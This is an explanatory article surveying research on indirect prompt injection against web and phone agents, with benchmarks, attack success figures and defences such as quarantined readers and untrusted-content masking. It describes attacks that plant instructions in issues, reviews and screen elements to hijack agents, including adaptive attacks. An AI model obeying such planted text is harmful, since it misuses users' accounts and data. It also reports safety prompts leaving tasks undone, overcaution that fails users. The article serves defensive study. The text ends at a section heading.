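# Defending AI agents against indirect prompt injection by limiting what attackers can write to and what agents can do

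## How planted instructions reach an agent, and how defences are measured

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working for a user, such as a product review, an email or a comment in a code file. If the agent follows them, the attacker can use the agent without breaking into anything. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023, and it still works. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, more than 8,000 times in total.

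### The agent loop

Most web agents run in a loop that goes by the name ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The controlling program captures the current page, as text or as a screenshot. It gives the model the user's goal, the history of the task so far and the page, and the model returns one action: click this, type that, open this address. The program carries out the action, adds the page and the action to the history, and captures whatever page comes next. In symbols, the action at step $t$ is

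$$a_t = M(g, h_t, o_t)$$

where $M$ is the model, $g$ the user's goal, $h_t$ the history and $o_t$ the latest page. An agent that chooses each action this way, after reading the latest page, is a reactive agent.

The user wrote $g$, but almost anyone may have written part of $o_t$. In *Position*, a paper on the design of web agents, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that one shopping page can combine a seller's listing, customer reviews, advertisements and the shop's own recommendations. Any part of a page that a third party can write is an attacker-writable region, and such regions are common on the web. The history $h_t$ adds to the risk because it can keep a stranger's sentence from step 2 in the model's input at step 5.

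For example, a user might ask an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, saying that the team is working on it. GitLab is a website where programmers store code and track work, and an "issue" is a page there that reports a bug or requests a feature. A stranger wrote this issue's description, which contains a bug report and a request to make the user's private profile public. The agent has to open the issue to post the comment, so the model receives the user's request and the stranger's request in one input, both in ordinary English.

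A person looking at the same screen would know who was speaking, because the description sits in a box under someone else's name. The model gets a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. It may well have learned to obey text from a web page less than text from the user, but nothing in its design enforces this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes current remedies as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably stop that attack by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, which is why the agency, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection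 risks*, says prompt injection may never be fixed as completely.

Planted instructions would matter little if the agent could only produce text. In the GitLab example, however, the agent's browser is logged in as the user, so when the agent opens the settings page and changes the profile, GitLab receives a valid request from a valid session. The stranger only had permission to write an issue, but the agent acted on it with the user's permission to change the profile. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use authority that the outsider lacks. The NCSC recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing the surrounding system on that assumption.

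### Two things an attacker can want

Piet and colleagues distinguish two attacker goals, and some defences stop one but do little against the other. Control-flow hijacking makes the agent perform operations outside the user's task, as in the GitLab example, where the user didn't ask for a change to the profile. Outcome manipulation leaves the task in place but corrupts a value or choice within it. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, but a seller's listing steers the agent into buying a copy from a less reputable brand. The agent still searches, compares and pays as the task requires.

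Hijacking resembles running the attacker's own code in ordinary software, while manipulation resembles changing a number inside a program that otherwise runs as written. Piet and colleagues exclude plain deception from both categories, such as a seller posting fake praise for the second-best headphones in the user's price range, because a human shopper might fall for it too. They do count a review that gets the agent to ignore the user's budget, because that attack exploits the model's tendency to obey text.

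### Where a defence can intervene

Some defences aim to make the model more resistant through training. Others add warnings to the prompt or filter the model's input and output for suspicious passages. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from system-level defences, which treat the agent as a computer system and control what its parts can read and do. Defences that use the structure of the application can intervene in three places, which the GitLab example illustrates.

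The system can limit what the agent reads. For instance, masking the issue's description removes the planted request before the model receives it, and the agent can still find the comment box. But masking gets in the way when the user wants a summary of the issue, because the agent then needs to read the stranger's text.

Another defence lets the agent read everything and uses a checker to judge whether an instruction or a proposed action serves the user's goal. This is easy when the user wants to post a comment and the planted instruction is to make a profile public, which does nothing towards that goal. It is harder when the planted instruction looks relevant. Xiang and colleagues describe a programmer who asks an agent to look into an issue and propose a fix, where the issue's steps for reproducing the bug would download and run a stranger's code. Human programmers fall for this too. The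 checker is also often a language model, so reading the raw page can mislead it too. Xiang and colleagues would therefore show such a checker only a structured record, such as the proposed change to the plan, and let it decide one narrow question.

The remaining defence is to limit which actions the agent can take. If its tools for this task only let it open issues and post comments, the profile stays private however persuasive the description is. The agent might still misuse a permitted action by posting a comment of the stranger's choosing.

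### Planner and quarantined reader

One design, which much later work builds on, limits both what the agent reads and what it can do. Xiang and colleagues credit it to the programmer Simon Willison, who published it in April 2023. The design splits the agent into a planner and a quarantined reader. The planner never reads untrusted content. It writes out the steps from the user's request alone, such as opening the issue, posting a specific comment and then stopping. When a step needs information from a stranger's text, the quarantined reader extracts it. The reader cannot act, and it can return only a restricted answer, such as a date, a yes or no, or one item from a list. Ordinary program code passes that answer to the step that needs it. In the GitLab example, text in the issue cannot add a visit to the settings page because the plan was complete before any model read the issue. CaMeL,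 a system from 2025, enforces this separation with a special-purpose interpreter.

The separation protects well against hijacking but poorly against manipulation. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains text that makes the model reading the listings always choose it, the agent follows its plan correctly and still returns the attacker's hotel. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave this example in *AgentDojo*, before CaMeL existed. Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less flexible. Xiang and colleagues imagine an agent that must fetch last week's sales from a billing service whose address has changed. An agent with a fixed plan would repeat the failed call, while a reactive agent would read the error, look up the new address and carry on. They conclude that general-purpose agents need some way to revise their plans based on what they find, and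 that making this safe is an open research problem.

### AgentDojo, WebArena and WASP

Researchers evaluate a defence by utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything would block every attack but complete no tasks.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent simulated applications in four areas: office work, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. Combining these with attacker goals from the same area yields 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where a third party could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. After each run, code checks the state of the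 simulated applications to determine, for example, whether money was transferred or a message was sent. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

In early tests, a simple defence called a "tool filter" cut the success rate of attacks on the model GPT-4o to 7.5%. The filter makes the model choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data, so an agent asked to summarise emails picks the tool for reading them and then cannot send any. The filter does not help in the 17% of cases where the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. It also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need.

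AgentDojo's agents call named operations such as "send money", so the meaning of an action is clear from its name. Agents that use real web pages act through clicks, which have no such names, and are usually tested on WebArena, a set of working websites that researchers host themselves. WebArena measures utility and includes no attackers. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark, uses sites from WebArena and its successor VisualWebArena: a shop, the shop's administration pages, classified advertisements, a forum, an encyclopaedia and GitLab.

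WASP adds them to VisualWebArena's copies of GitLab and Reddit, and allows the attacker only what an ordinary stranger could do there, such as opening an issue or posting a comment. The example above combines one of WASP's user tasks, commenting on a GitLab issue, with one of its attacker goals, making the user's profile public. WASP is a small benchmark. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on restricting browser agents, notes that WASP covers 21 attacker goals on two websites, with two user tasks for each site, and that its fixed attacks seldom succeed from start to finish.

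### What prompts, delimiters and filters achieve

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how well defences work when they take less work than rebuilding an agent around a planner. Their benchmark, INFUSE, tests agents that work through a command line on 40 longer tasks, such as fixing bugs or deploying software, with 56 attack scenarios. Across 19 models and 26,220 attacks without any defence, the average success rate was 19.6%. They compared defences on five models, using tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, with an undefended success rate of 58.2%.

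| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Prompt wording | 14.3% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | about 26% |
| Paraphrasing untrusted text | about 42% |
| Filter models (Llama Guard, Qwen Guard) | about 44% |

The prompt identifies the user's task as the only source of instructions and repeats this rule after everything the agent reads. Delimiters label each piece of incoming text with its source. The filters are separate models that block text they classify as malicious, and here they missed most attacks. Paraphrasing made attacks succeed more often for two of the five models.

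Adding a few sentences to the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, which is impressive, but about one attack in seven still succeeded. The effect on utility varied widely, as the same wording raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. All five models were small or inexpensive, and for four of them the prompt-based defences ran on only seven of the ten tasks, so the rows of the table are not all based on the same tasks.

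Nguyen and colleagues also tested two structural defences, adapting CaMeL's data-flow policy and another permission system, Progent, to command-line agents. Neither produced a measurable drop in attack success. They acknowledge that the test is narrow, because they did not port the full CaMeL system. One plausible reason for the failure is that a command line offers a single, almost unlimited operation ("run this command"), which gives a policy little basis for separating safe actions from harmful ones. Training a model to resist injections worked better. The larger version of Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, cut attack success from 29.6% to 7.8%.

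### Why the percentages do not line up

It would be a mistake to compare all the defences in one table and choose the one with the lowest attack success rate, for several reasons found in INFUSE alone.

Its undefended rate is 19.6% or 58.2%, depending on which tasks one counts. The rate also varies with the method of judging, from 19.6% when a language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent to 15.4% when programs checked for concrete traces, such as a changed file. The two methods can also rank models differently. By the judge's count, GPT-5.4 was slightly safer than Gemma 3 27B (12.6% against 13.8%), but by the program checks it was twice as vulnerable (19.6% against 9.8%). For a similar reason, WASP scores diversion and completed harm separately. Its agents often started the attacker's task but failed to finish it, so a study that reports diversion will show a far higher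 rate than one that reports completed harm.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that hit a spending limit and stopped early, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting it as robustness.

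Attack success also depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same underlying models, only 22.4% still worked. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that attacks succeeded in 25% of tasks on average across six models, and that small changes to the interface or context can have a large effect. The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives AgentDojo more than 900 cases, while the original had 629.

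Comparing results with and without a defence in the same study is more reliable, but it still misses whatever the benchmark doesn't test. By a count that Xiang and colleagues cite, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions along the way, which favours designs that fix the plan in advance. Nearly all benchmarks also use fixed attack texts, whereas a real attacker could adapt the attack to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

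## MIRAGE: injections through ordinary user content in mobile apps

Many AI agents that operate a phone work from screenshots alone, without page code or a list of buttons. A shop's "Add to Cart" button and a stranger's review therefore reach the model as pixels in the same picture. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often text in regions attackers can write to misleads such agents. A separate paper from June 2026, also called *MIRAGE*, deals with web agents.

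The attacker in the May study can only do what any user of the app can do, such as post a review, a comment or a message. In one example, a user wants to find reviews about a product's battery life, and a planted review gets the agent to put the product in the shopping cart instead. Some earlier studies let the attacker do more, such as edit a page's code or tamper with the model's training data. A developer can try to prevent those things, but an app that depends on user content has to let strangers post.

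### 1,111 screenshots, one action each

Guo and colleagues collected 96 clean screenshots from ten apps: Facebook, WhatsApp, Amazon, Instagram, Shop, Spotify, Telegram, Temu, TikTok and X. They used an image-editing model to place attacker text in regions where users can post, producing 1,111 test images. They posted nothing to the live apps. Each image is paired with an ordinary user goal and one of eleven attacker aims, such as getting the agent to open an external link, follow an account, grant a permission or end the task early.

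The agent receives the image and the goal and returns one of six actions: tap, type, swipe, go back, wait or end the task. The attack succeeds if the agent returns the action the attacker wanted. There is no history, so in the notation of the previous section, the agent computes $M(g, s')$, where $s'$ is the altered screenshot.

All five models were vulnerable. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 30.2%, and Qwen3-VL-32B the lowest, at 23.0%. The other three were GLM-4.5V and two smaller versions of Qwen3-VL.

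### The attacker's aim mattered most

Success depended far more on what the attacker wanted than on which model ran the agent.

| What varied | Lowest average | Highest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | 8% (go back) | 72% (wait) | 64 points |
| App | 20% (TikTok) | 43% (Amazon) | 23 points |
| Model | 23.0% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 30.2% (GPT-4o-mini) | 7 points |

Guo and colleagues attribute the differences in success between attack aims to what users normally see in apps. Apps often display requests to wait, so an agent may treat one as ordinary guidance, but user content rarely gives anyone a reason to go back. Success rates for three other aims fell between those for waiting and going back. Attacks got the agent to open an external link 40% of the time, end the task early 26% of the time and grant a permission 20% of the time.

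Making the agent wait is the easiest aim and one of the least harmful. It wastes some time, while getting the agent to grant a permission could expose the user's data. The samples are spread almost evenly over the eleven aims, so the overall rate of 23–30% depends partly on which aims were included and is a poor measure of how much damage an attacker could do.

Guo and colleagues attribute the differences between apps to the amount of user content on the screen. Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu show large cards of it, while chat bubbles and short video captions leave an attacker less room. This explanation is plausible, but the Amazon figure is weak evidence for it because it comes from only 59 samples covering 7 of the 11 aims. The aim matters so much that the four missing ones could account for some of the gap. The 35% figure for X is better evidence because it comes from 117 samples.

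Larger models did slightly better. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the rate fell from 28.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 23.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Choosing one of these five models over another would improve security only a little.

### Why judging by appearance fails

Guo and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that filtering out screens that look wrong is a good defence, although it needs no change to the agent or the app.

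MIRAGE used a language model to rate the realism of 200 images and compared each rating with the share of the five agents that the image misled. The correlation was close to zero (ρ = −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). A filter that removed the least realistic images would therefore remove about the same share of successful attacks as of failed ones.

This result is less certain because realism is hard to rate. When three people rated a set of images, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the language model's ratings matched theirs only loosely. Such noise pushes correlations towards zero, so it could have hidden a modest link between realism and success. A comparison with AgentHazard, an earlier set of attacks, is consistent with the correlation, though. People rated AgentHazard's images as less realistic than MIRAGE's (2.52 against 3.02 out of 5), but its attacks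 succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps that both sets cover. The two sets also differ in their attackers' aims, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

Guo and colleagues also tested a filter by asking a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whether each screenshot was authentic and unmodified. It flagged 652 of the 1,111 attacks (58.7%) but also 35 of the 96 clean screens (36.5%).

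At that rate, the filter would raise about seven false alarms in a task that passes through 20 clean screens, and the agent would have to stop or ask the user each time. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in practice than in the test. If one attacked screen turned up for every 100 clean ones, the filter would raise 36 or 37 false alarms for each attacked screen, and about 62 for each attack it caught.

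Guo and colleagues raised the confidence the filter needed to flag a screen from 0.50 to 0.95, but this hardly helped. False alarms fell only to 33.3%, and detection fell to 47.2%. Results also varied widely by app. The filter flagged 70% of clean Spotify screens, so its alarms there were almost meaningless. On Amazon, it flagged no clean screens but missed more than half of the attacks.

Real attacks would probably be harder to catch than these edited screenshots. The filter's prompt listed signs of editing to look for, such as mismatched fonts, colours and alignment. A real attacker would post a review, which the app would display like any other, with none of those signs. A better classifier might therefore do well on the 1,111 test images and still miss attacks in a real app, unless it also considered any request made in the text.

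### What a single screenshot leaves out

MIRAGE covers one step of a task, so it does not measure whether an agent that taps the wrong button would notice and recover at the next step, or whether any harm would follow.

Guo and colleagues also did not measure how often the agents choose the right action on the unaltered screenshots, so some of the successful attacks may be ordinary mistakes. This matters most for attacks that try to make the agent tap something, because the user goals are loose enough that several regions of the screen are reasonable targets, and an agent could tap the attacker's region without following the injection. It matters less for attacks that try to make the agent wait, which it has little reason to do on a normal screen.

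The choice of models also limits the results, since all five are fairly small or old by late-2026 standards and none is a specialised phone agent.

Guo and colleagues conclude that an effective defence must use the meaning of the planted text, the grounding of actions, or the app's information about which regions users control, but they did not test any of these approaches.

MIRAGE suggests that user-written regions are hard to find from pixels. To build the test images, it used a vision model to mark these regions on the 96 screenshots. The model proposed 728, and a second model dropped 209 and added 109. A defender who wanted to mask strangers' text on a screenshot would have to find the same regions, and an attacker could use any that the defender's model missed.

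### Newer agents on whole tasks

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) filled several of these gaps. Its benchmark has 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, which run in emulators (simulated phones). The attacker's text appears in emails, messages, web pages, social posts, stored files or the output of tools. After the agent works through the whole task, a program checks the state of the phone to see, for example, whether an email went to the attacker. A language model judges the unclear cases. On 76 of these, it agreed with a human expert 70 times.

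The benchmark separates agents that resist an attack from agents that never encounter it. If $N_{\text{att}}$ is the number of runs in which the agent carried out the attack fully or in part, and $N_{\text{rf}}$ the number in which it failed before reaching the planted text, then the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{att}}}{142 - N_{\text{rf}}}$$

Across six agents, this rate ranged from 40.4% to 66.9%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 47.5%. Both models are newer than GPT-4o-mini but are now about a year old.

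MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating phones, had the lowest rate, but it failed to reach the attacker's text in 53 of the 142 tasks. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern within the Gemini 3 family, where the more capable versions more often reached the attacker's text and more often followed it.

Chen and colleagues also ran one agent, based on Qwen3.5, without any attack. It completed 89 of the 142 tasks, compared with 58 under attack. Most of the drop was in tasks the agent did entirely through the screen, where completions fell from 59 to 35. In tasks that also used structured tools, completions fell only from 15 to 14. They think the fixed format of tool output makes it harder for planted text to pass as an instruction, although with so few tasks this is tentative. Most hijacked runs were on tasks the agent also failed without an attack, perhaps because a struggling agent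 takes the attacker's simple request as a way forward.

Unlike Guo and colleagues, they tested defences that try to stop the agent from acting on planted text. One was a safety prompt, which tells the model to distrust content from the environment. The other combined a prompt of this kind with a scanner for injected text and a check before each action, which held back actions with unauthorised recipients, risky operations or steps beyond the user's task. These are the results for Qwen3.5, counting only runs that reached the planted text:

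| Defence | Attack carried out, fully or in part | User's task completed safely | Neither | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 58 | 2 | 51.6% |
| Safety prompt | 47 | 60 | 20 | 37.0% |
| Prompt, scanner and action check | 45 | 57 | 24 | 35.7% |

The safety prompt prevented 17 attacks, but the number of runs in which the agent achieved nothing rose by 18. In effect, the agent gave up where it would previously have obeyed the attacker. This is better for the user than a leaked document, but the user's task still isn't done.

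The scanner and the action check added almost nothing. The difference between 37.0% and 35.7% is two attacks, and Chen and colleagues ran each setting only once. They report that the scanner did well against text that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, but most of the planted text in the benchmark looked like ordinary app content. They think a detector would have to consider where text came from and whether it conflicts with the user's goal. Testing this one combination does not show how well a more careful action guard would work. DeAction, covered in a later section, is built around an action check.

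### When the attack adapts to the agent

All of these rates come from fixed attack texts. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that adapts to each agent, with up to 15 attempts per task. It contains 83 attacks across 12 apps. Of these, 44 use ordinary text such as emails and posts, which is the threat MIRAGE studies. The other 39 show a fake dialog box inside a tampered copy of an app, so they only work if the user has installed that copy.

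Adaptive attacks succeeded 85.1–86.3% of the time across three agents, two of them based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fixed templates from earlier benchmarks succeeded 6.8–34.5% of the time. Adaptive attacks limited to ordinary text succeeded 78.0–81.8% of the time.

These figures are for an attacker who can test injections on the same agent beforehand. Someone who posts a single comment without testing would probably succeed less often, but anyone can test against an agent that is sold to the public.

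Jin and colleagues also found that a hijacked agent often still finishes the user's task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened in 68.1% of the successful attacks they could check, excluding those meant to sabotage the task. A user who looks only at the finished task would miss these attacks.

Ten people rated a sample of successful attacks. For the ordinary-text attacks, they rated the appearance of the planted content 4.3 out of 5 and the plausibility of the requested action 3.2. These ratings are consistent with the idea that the requested action reveals an attack more than its appearance does, but the sample included only ten attacks of this type.

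Jin and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest comparing on-screen instructions with the user's request and monitoring for unexpected data transfers or changes to settings.

### Recording where each element came from

Besides pixels, some phone agents use Android's accessibility service, which exists for tools such as screen readers and describes the screen as a tree of elements with their text, type and position. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) found that agents obey text planted in this tree too, including text that a person looking at the phone cannot see, even though the tree's details could help agents tell a button from a comment.

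MIRAGE tested two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real phones in 420 trials. The attacker usually tried to make the agent leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, as a harmless stand-in for something worse. With the model Gemma 4 31B, attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time on MobileRun and 75.0% on Mobile-Use. With Qwen3.6 35B, the rates were 54.4% and 15.0%.

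The MobileRun figures include an attack on a stored guide that only MobileRun uses, and that attack always succeeded. On the eight routes that both frameworks share, the MobileRun averages are 80% and 49%. Each configuration ran only five times per route, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 75.0% and 15.0% on the same framework is large enough to show that the choice of model can matter much more than it did among the five models in MIRAGE.

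Giving the agent a screenshot alongside the tree was not a reliable fix. For Gemma, adding the screenshot cut attack success from 89% to 62% when MobileRun used a separate planning step, but raised it from 85% to 90% when it did not. Hidden text, which did not appear in the screenshot, still misled Gemma in all ten MobileRun trials in which the model could also see the screen.

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that agents record which app every interface element came from, which part of the interface it belongs to and whether the user can see it. The agent could still summarise text from a web page, notification or calendar entry, but that text could not change the agent's plan without the user's permission. They also propose that the system check any move to another app against the user's task before it happens, so that opening the settings while summarising a shopping list would require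 confirmation. They have not evaluated these proposals on their benchmark.

In October 2026, Ahn and Lee tested part of the idea in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, and their results show that the outcome depends heavily on how detailed the label is. They built a monitor that uses Android's record of which app supplied each element. If the agent has read anything from an untrusted app in the past 60 seconds, the monitor blocks any action with side effects, such as sending a message, unless the user confirms it.

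Two small models chose the attacker's action in all 19 attack trials, and the monitor blocked it each time. The monitor also blocked all 20 legitimate messages that the test software submitted after the agents had read untrusted content. No user was present to confirm actions, so the monitor in effect banned the agents from acting after reading such content.

Such a ban would interfere with a lot of ordinary work. Ahn and Lee examined 33 AgentDojo tasks that involve an action with a sensitive detail, such as a recipient or an amount. In 13 of them, at least one such detail appears only in the application's content, not in the user's request. For example, a user might ask to invite "the same participants" as in an earlier meeting.

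Stronger models may still need the monitor. In Ahn and Lee's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the attacker's target in none of 59 attempts, but those trials used fixed attack texts. Fixed texts also did poorly against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attacks did better once Jin and colleagues let them adapt.

A more basic flaw is that a label naming only the app cannot distinguish between sources within it. Ahn and Lee displayed a web page inside an app, with a second page from another source embedded in it. The browser component had the origin of each page, but the accessibility data they inspected identified only the app. They found the same gap on an unmodified version of Android. A second prototype supplies the missing origin through a modified browser. In 24 live trials with it, the agent never picked an item from a forbidden source, so the trials do not show whether the prototype would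 block such a choice.

The same flaw applies to the attacks in MIRAGE. A planted review and the "Add to Cart" button both come from the Amazon app, so if the monitor trusts Amazon, it trusts both. Ahn and Lee acknowledge that it cannot distinguish between pieces of content within a trusted app. A useful label would have to identify which box holds a customer's words, as the code of a web page often does.

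## Untrusted Content Masking: hiding the parts of a page that strangers can write

A browser stores a web page as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). On a shopping page, the "Add to Cart" button and a customer's review are separate elements, and they usually have different names in the page's code because the site's programmers needed to style them differently. A program can therefore locate the review without reading its text, which is much harder to do from a phone screenshot.

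*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) describes a defence that hides every region of a page that an attacker can write to before the agent sees the page. The agent is otherwise an ordinary reactive agent. If it needs to know something about a hidden region, it can question a quarantined reader, which can return a number or a "yes" but not a sentence.

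### From label to placeholder

The site's owner first labels the elements that hold untrusted content, meaning anything the owner cannot vouch for. This includes reviews, comments, and listings from other companies. The label is an attribute in the page's code and comes with a short name such as "merchant-name".

When the page loads, a script finds the labelled elements, hides their content and shows a placeholder in each, such as "merchant-name:3". The script keeps watching the page, so it also masks comments that load later. The agent's screenshot then shows the menus, buttons and layout, and that a review exists, but not the review's text. The agent may click a placeholder that works as a link or button, but clicking does not reveal the hidden text.

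In the GitLab example from the first section, the agent sees a placeholder instead of the issue's description and can still post its comment, because that task doesn't require the description.

### Typed answers from a quarantined reader

Other tasks require a stranger's text. For example, a user might want the agent to post one comment if the issue mentions critical data loss and a different one if it does not. In these cases, the agent calls a tool and specifies a placeholder, a question in plain English, the type of answer it wants and any limits on that answer. The tool passes the hidden text to the quarantined reader, which writes brief reasoning and an answer. The agent never receives the reasoning, and it receives the answer only if it has the right type.

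| Type of answer | What the agent must fix in advance | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Nothing | Does this issue mention critical data loss? |
| Whole number | Minimum and maximum | How many steps does this procedure have? |
| Decimal number | Minimum and maximum | What price does this seller ask? |
| Date | Nothing | When does this offer end? |
| Fixed option | A list of at most ten options | Is this review positive, negative or neutral? |

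The idea of typed answers comes from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), which argues that an integer or a boolean, unlike free text, cannot express a command. In that design, the developer sets the type of each piece of data beforehand, whereas Nikolić and colleagues let the agent choose both the question and the type during the task.

In the notation of the first section, the agent now computes

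$$a_t = M(g, h_t, m(o_t))$$

where $m(o_t)$ is the page with its labelled regions hidden. The history $h_t$ includes the answers $r_1, \dots, r_k$ received so far, and each $r_i$ comes from a set $R_i$ that the agent fixed before the quarantined reader saw the text. The most a stranger's text can do is determine which values come back from those sets. With three yes-or-no questions, for instance, there are eight possible combinations of answers, and none of them contains an instruction.

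An agent could defeat this protection by extracting hidden text letter by letter. The system therefore allows at most five questions about each element per task, and the agent's instructions forbid using the list of options to guess unknown text. Five questions with ten options each can distinguish 100,000 cases, enough to spell out about three letters. Numbers have looser limits because the agent can set a wide range, but the agent would have to decode a number into words before it could work as an instruction.

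Some questions, such as which new feature an issue requests, have no typed answer. If the agent declares a task unsolvable, the system offers it a version of the quarantined reader that can return free text. The user sees the agent's question, the stranger's text and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before the agent receives it.

This makes the user the last line of defence. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) warn in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that people who face such prompts repeatedly start to approve them without checking. Nikolić and colleagues measured the free-text option only on tasks without attacks, so their results do not show how often a user would let a malicious answer through.

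### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee does not require any model to resist an injection. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker whose text reaches a model can dictate everything the model outputs. Even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined reader, the agent still receives only typed answers.

The guarantee requires an honest site owner, because a dishonest one could put instructions in an element labelled as trusted. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using the system only on a list of trusted domains and using weaker defences elsewhere. They consider this practical because about 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic.

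The labels must also be complete. If the owner misses even one element, it stays visible and exposes the agent to whatever strangers write there. Finally, the site must have no flaw that lets text escape its region. In cross-site scripting, for example, a stranger's comment runs as code in the visitor's browser, and that code could remove a label or write text into a trusted part of the page. Websites have had to guard against this for decades, and Nikolić and colleagues leave that defense to the sites.

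No such labels are in general use, so site owners would have to add them. This seems to take little work. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, using only 15 to 30 rules per site, such as "every element of the class 'review-text' is untrusted". Sites may also be willing to adapt their pages for agents. OpenAI already asks owners to add descriptive tags for its ChatGPT Atlas browser. In its guidance on WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools to an agent, Google (2026) recommends a related label, an "untrusted content" hint for tools that return user-generated content. The hint marks content as untrusted for the agent's developer but doesn't hide it. Chrome also limits which sites an agent can use, but these limits, covered in the next section, apply to whole sites rather than to parts of a page.

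Masking also doesn't stop the user's private data from going where it shouldn't. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) added this protection with a second label that lists who may read each element. The system can then stop an agent from pasting a saved card number into a public comment, even if both are on the same site.

### Utility and cost

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites for their main test, including a bank, a shop, a forum and an email service. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required information from masked regions. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents three times each, and always used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the quarantined reader. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, including the tasks that relied on typed answers.

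The median task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much as with the undefended agent, depending on the model and the group of tasks. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues think that hiding irrelevant text made the useful controls easier to find, so an agent might use a filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

This is a favourable setting, because the same people built the sites, labelled them and wrote the tasks. GitLab is a harder test. They added labels to a working copy of it and used 41 task templates from WebArena, which are tasks with blanks for details such as a project's name. Masking preserved most of the undefended agents' utility, but the agents declared four templates unsolvable:

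- changing the title of a project's website in its code
- finding the email address of the contributor with the most commits (saved changes) to a branch
- finding the name of a project's top contributor
- listing a project's top three contributors

All four are ordinary requests that need free text from a masked region. When users approved the free text, the masked agents completed as many tasks as the undefended ones.

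Tasks on other sites may need free text more often. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system on 400 WebArena tasks. That system also masks untrusted regions, but its quarantined model can return free text, which the agent can paste into a form without reading it. Free text made up 47.6% of all answers and more than three quarters of those on the shop's administration pages. These figures probably overstate the need, because an agent that can easily get free text may request it when a yes or no would do. But they suggest that failures could be more common on other websites than the four in 41 templates found here.

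*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the masking system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a larger set of GitLab tasks. The masked agent completed 116 of 154 tasks (75.3%), compared with 92.9% for the paper's own system, Baya. An undefended browser agent completed 64.9%, but it was limited to 30 steps per task while the masked agent was allowed 120, so its lower score does not show that masking helps agents complete tasks.

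They also found it expensive, at an average of $4.01 and nearly eight minutes per task. Their undefended agents cost well under a dollar, but differed from the masked agent in many ways besides masking, including the limit on steps. Someone paying for the agent would care about the mean, but Nikolić and colleagues reported medians, which largely hide the cost of the occasional task on which the agent uses up all its steps and fails. They acknowledge that such failures were the largest outliers on GitLab.

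### The attack test

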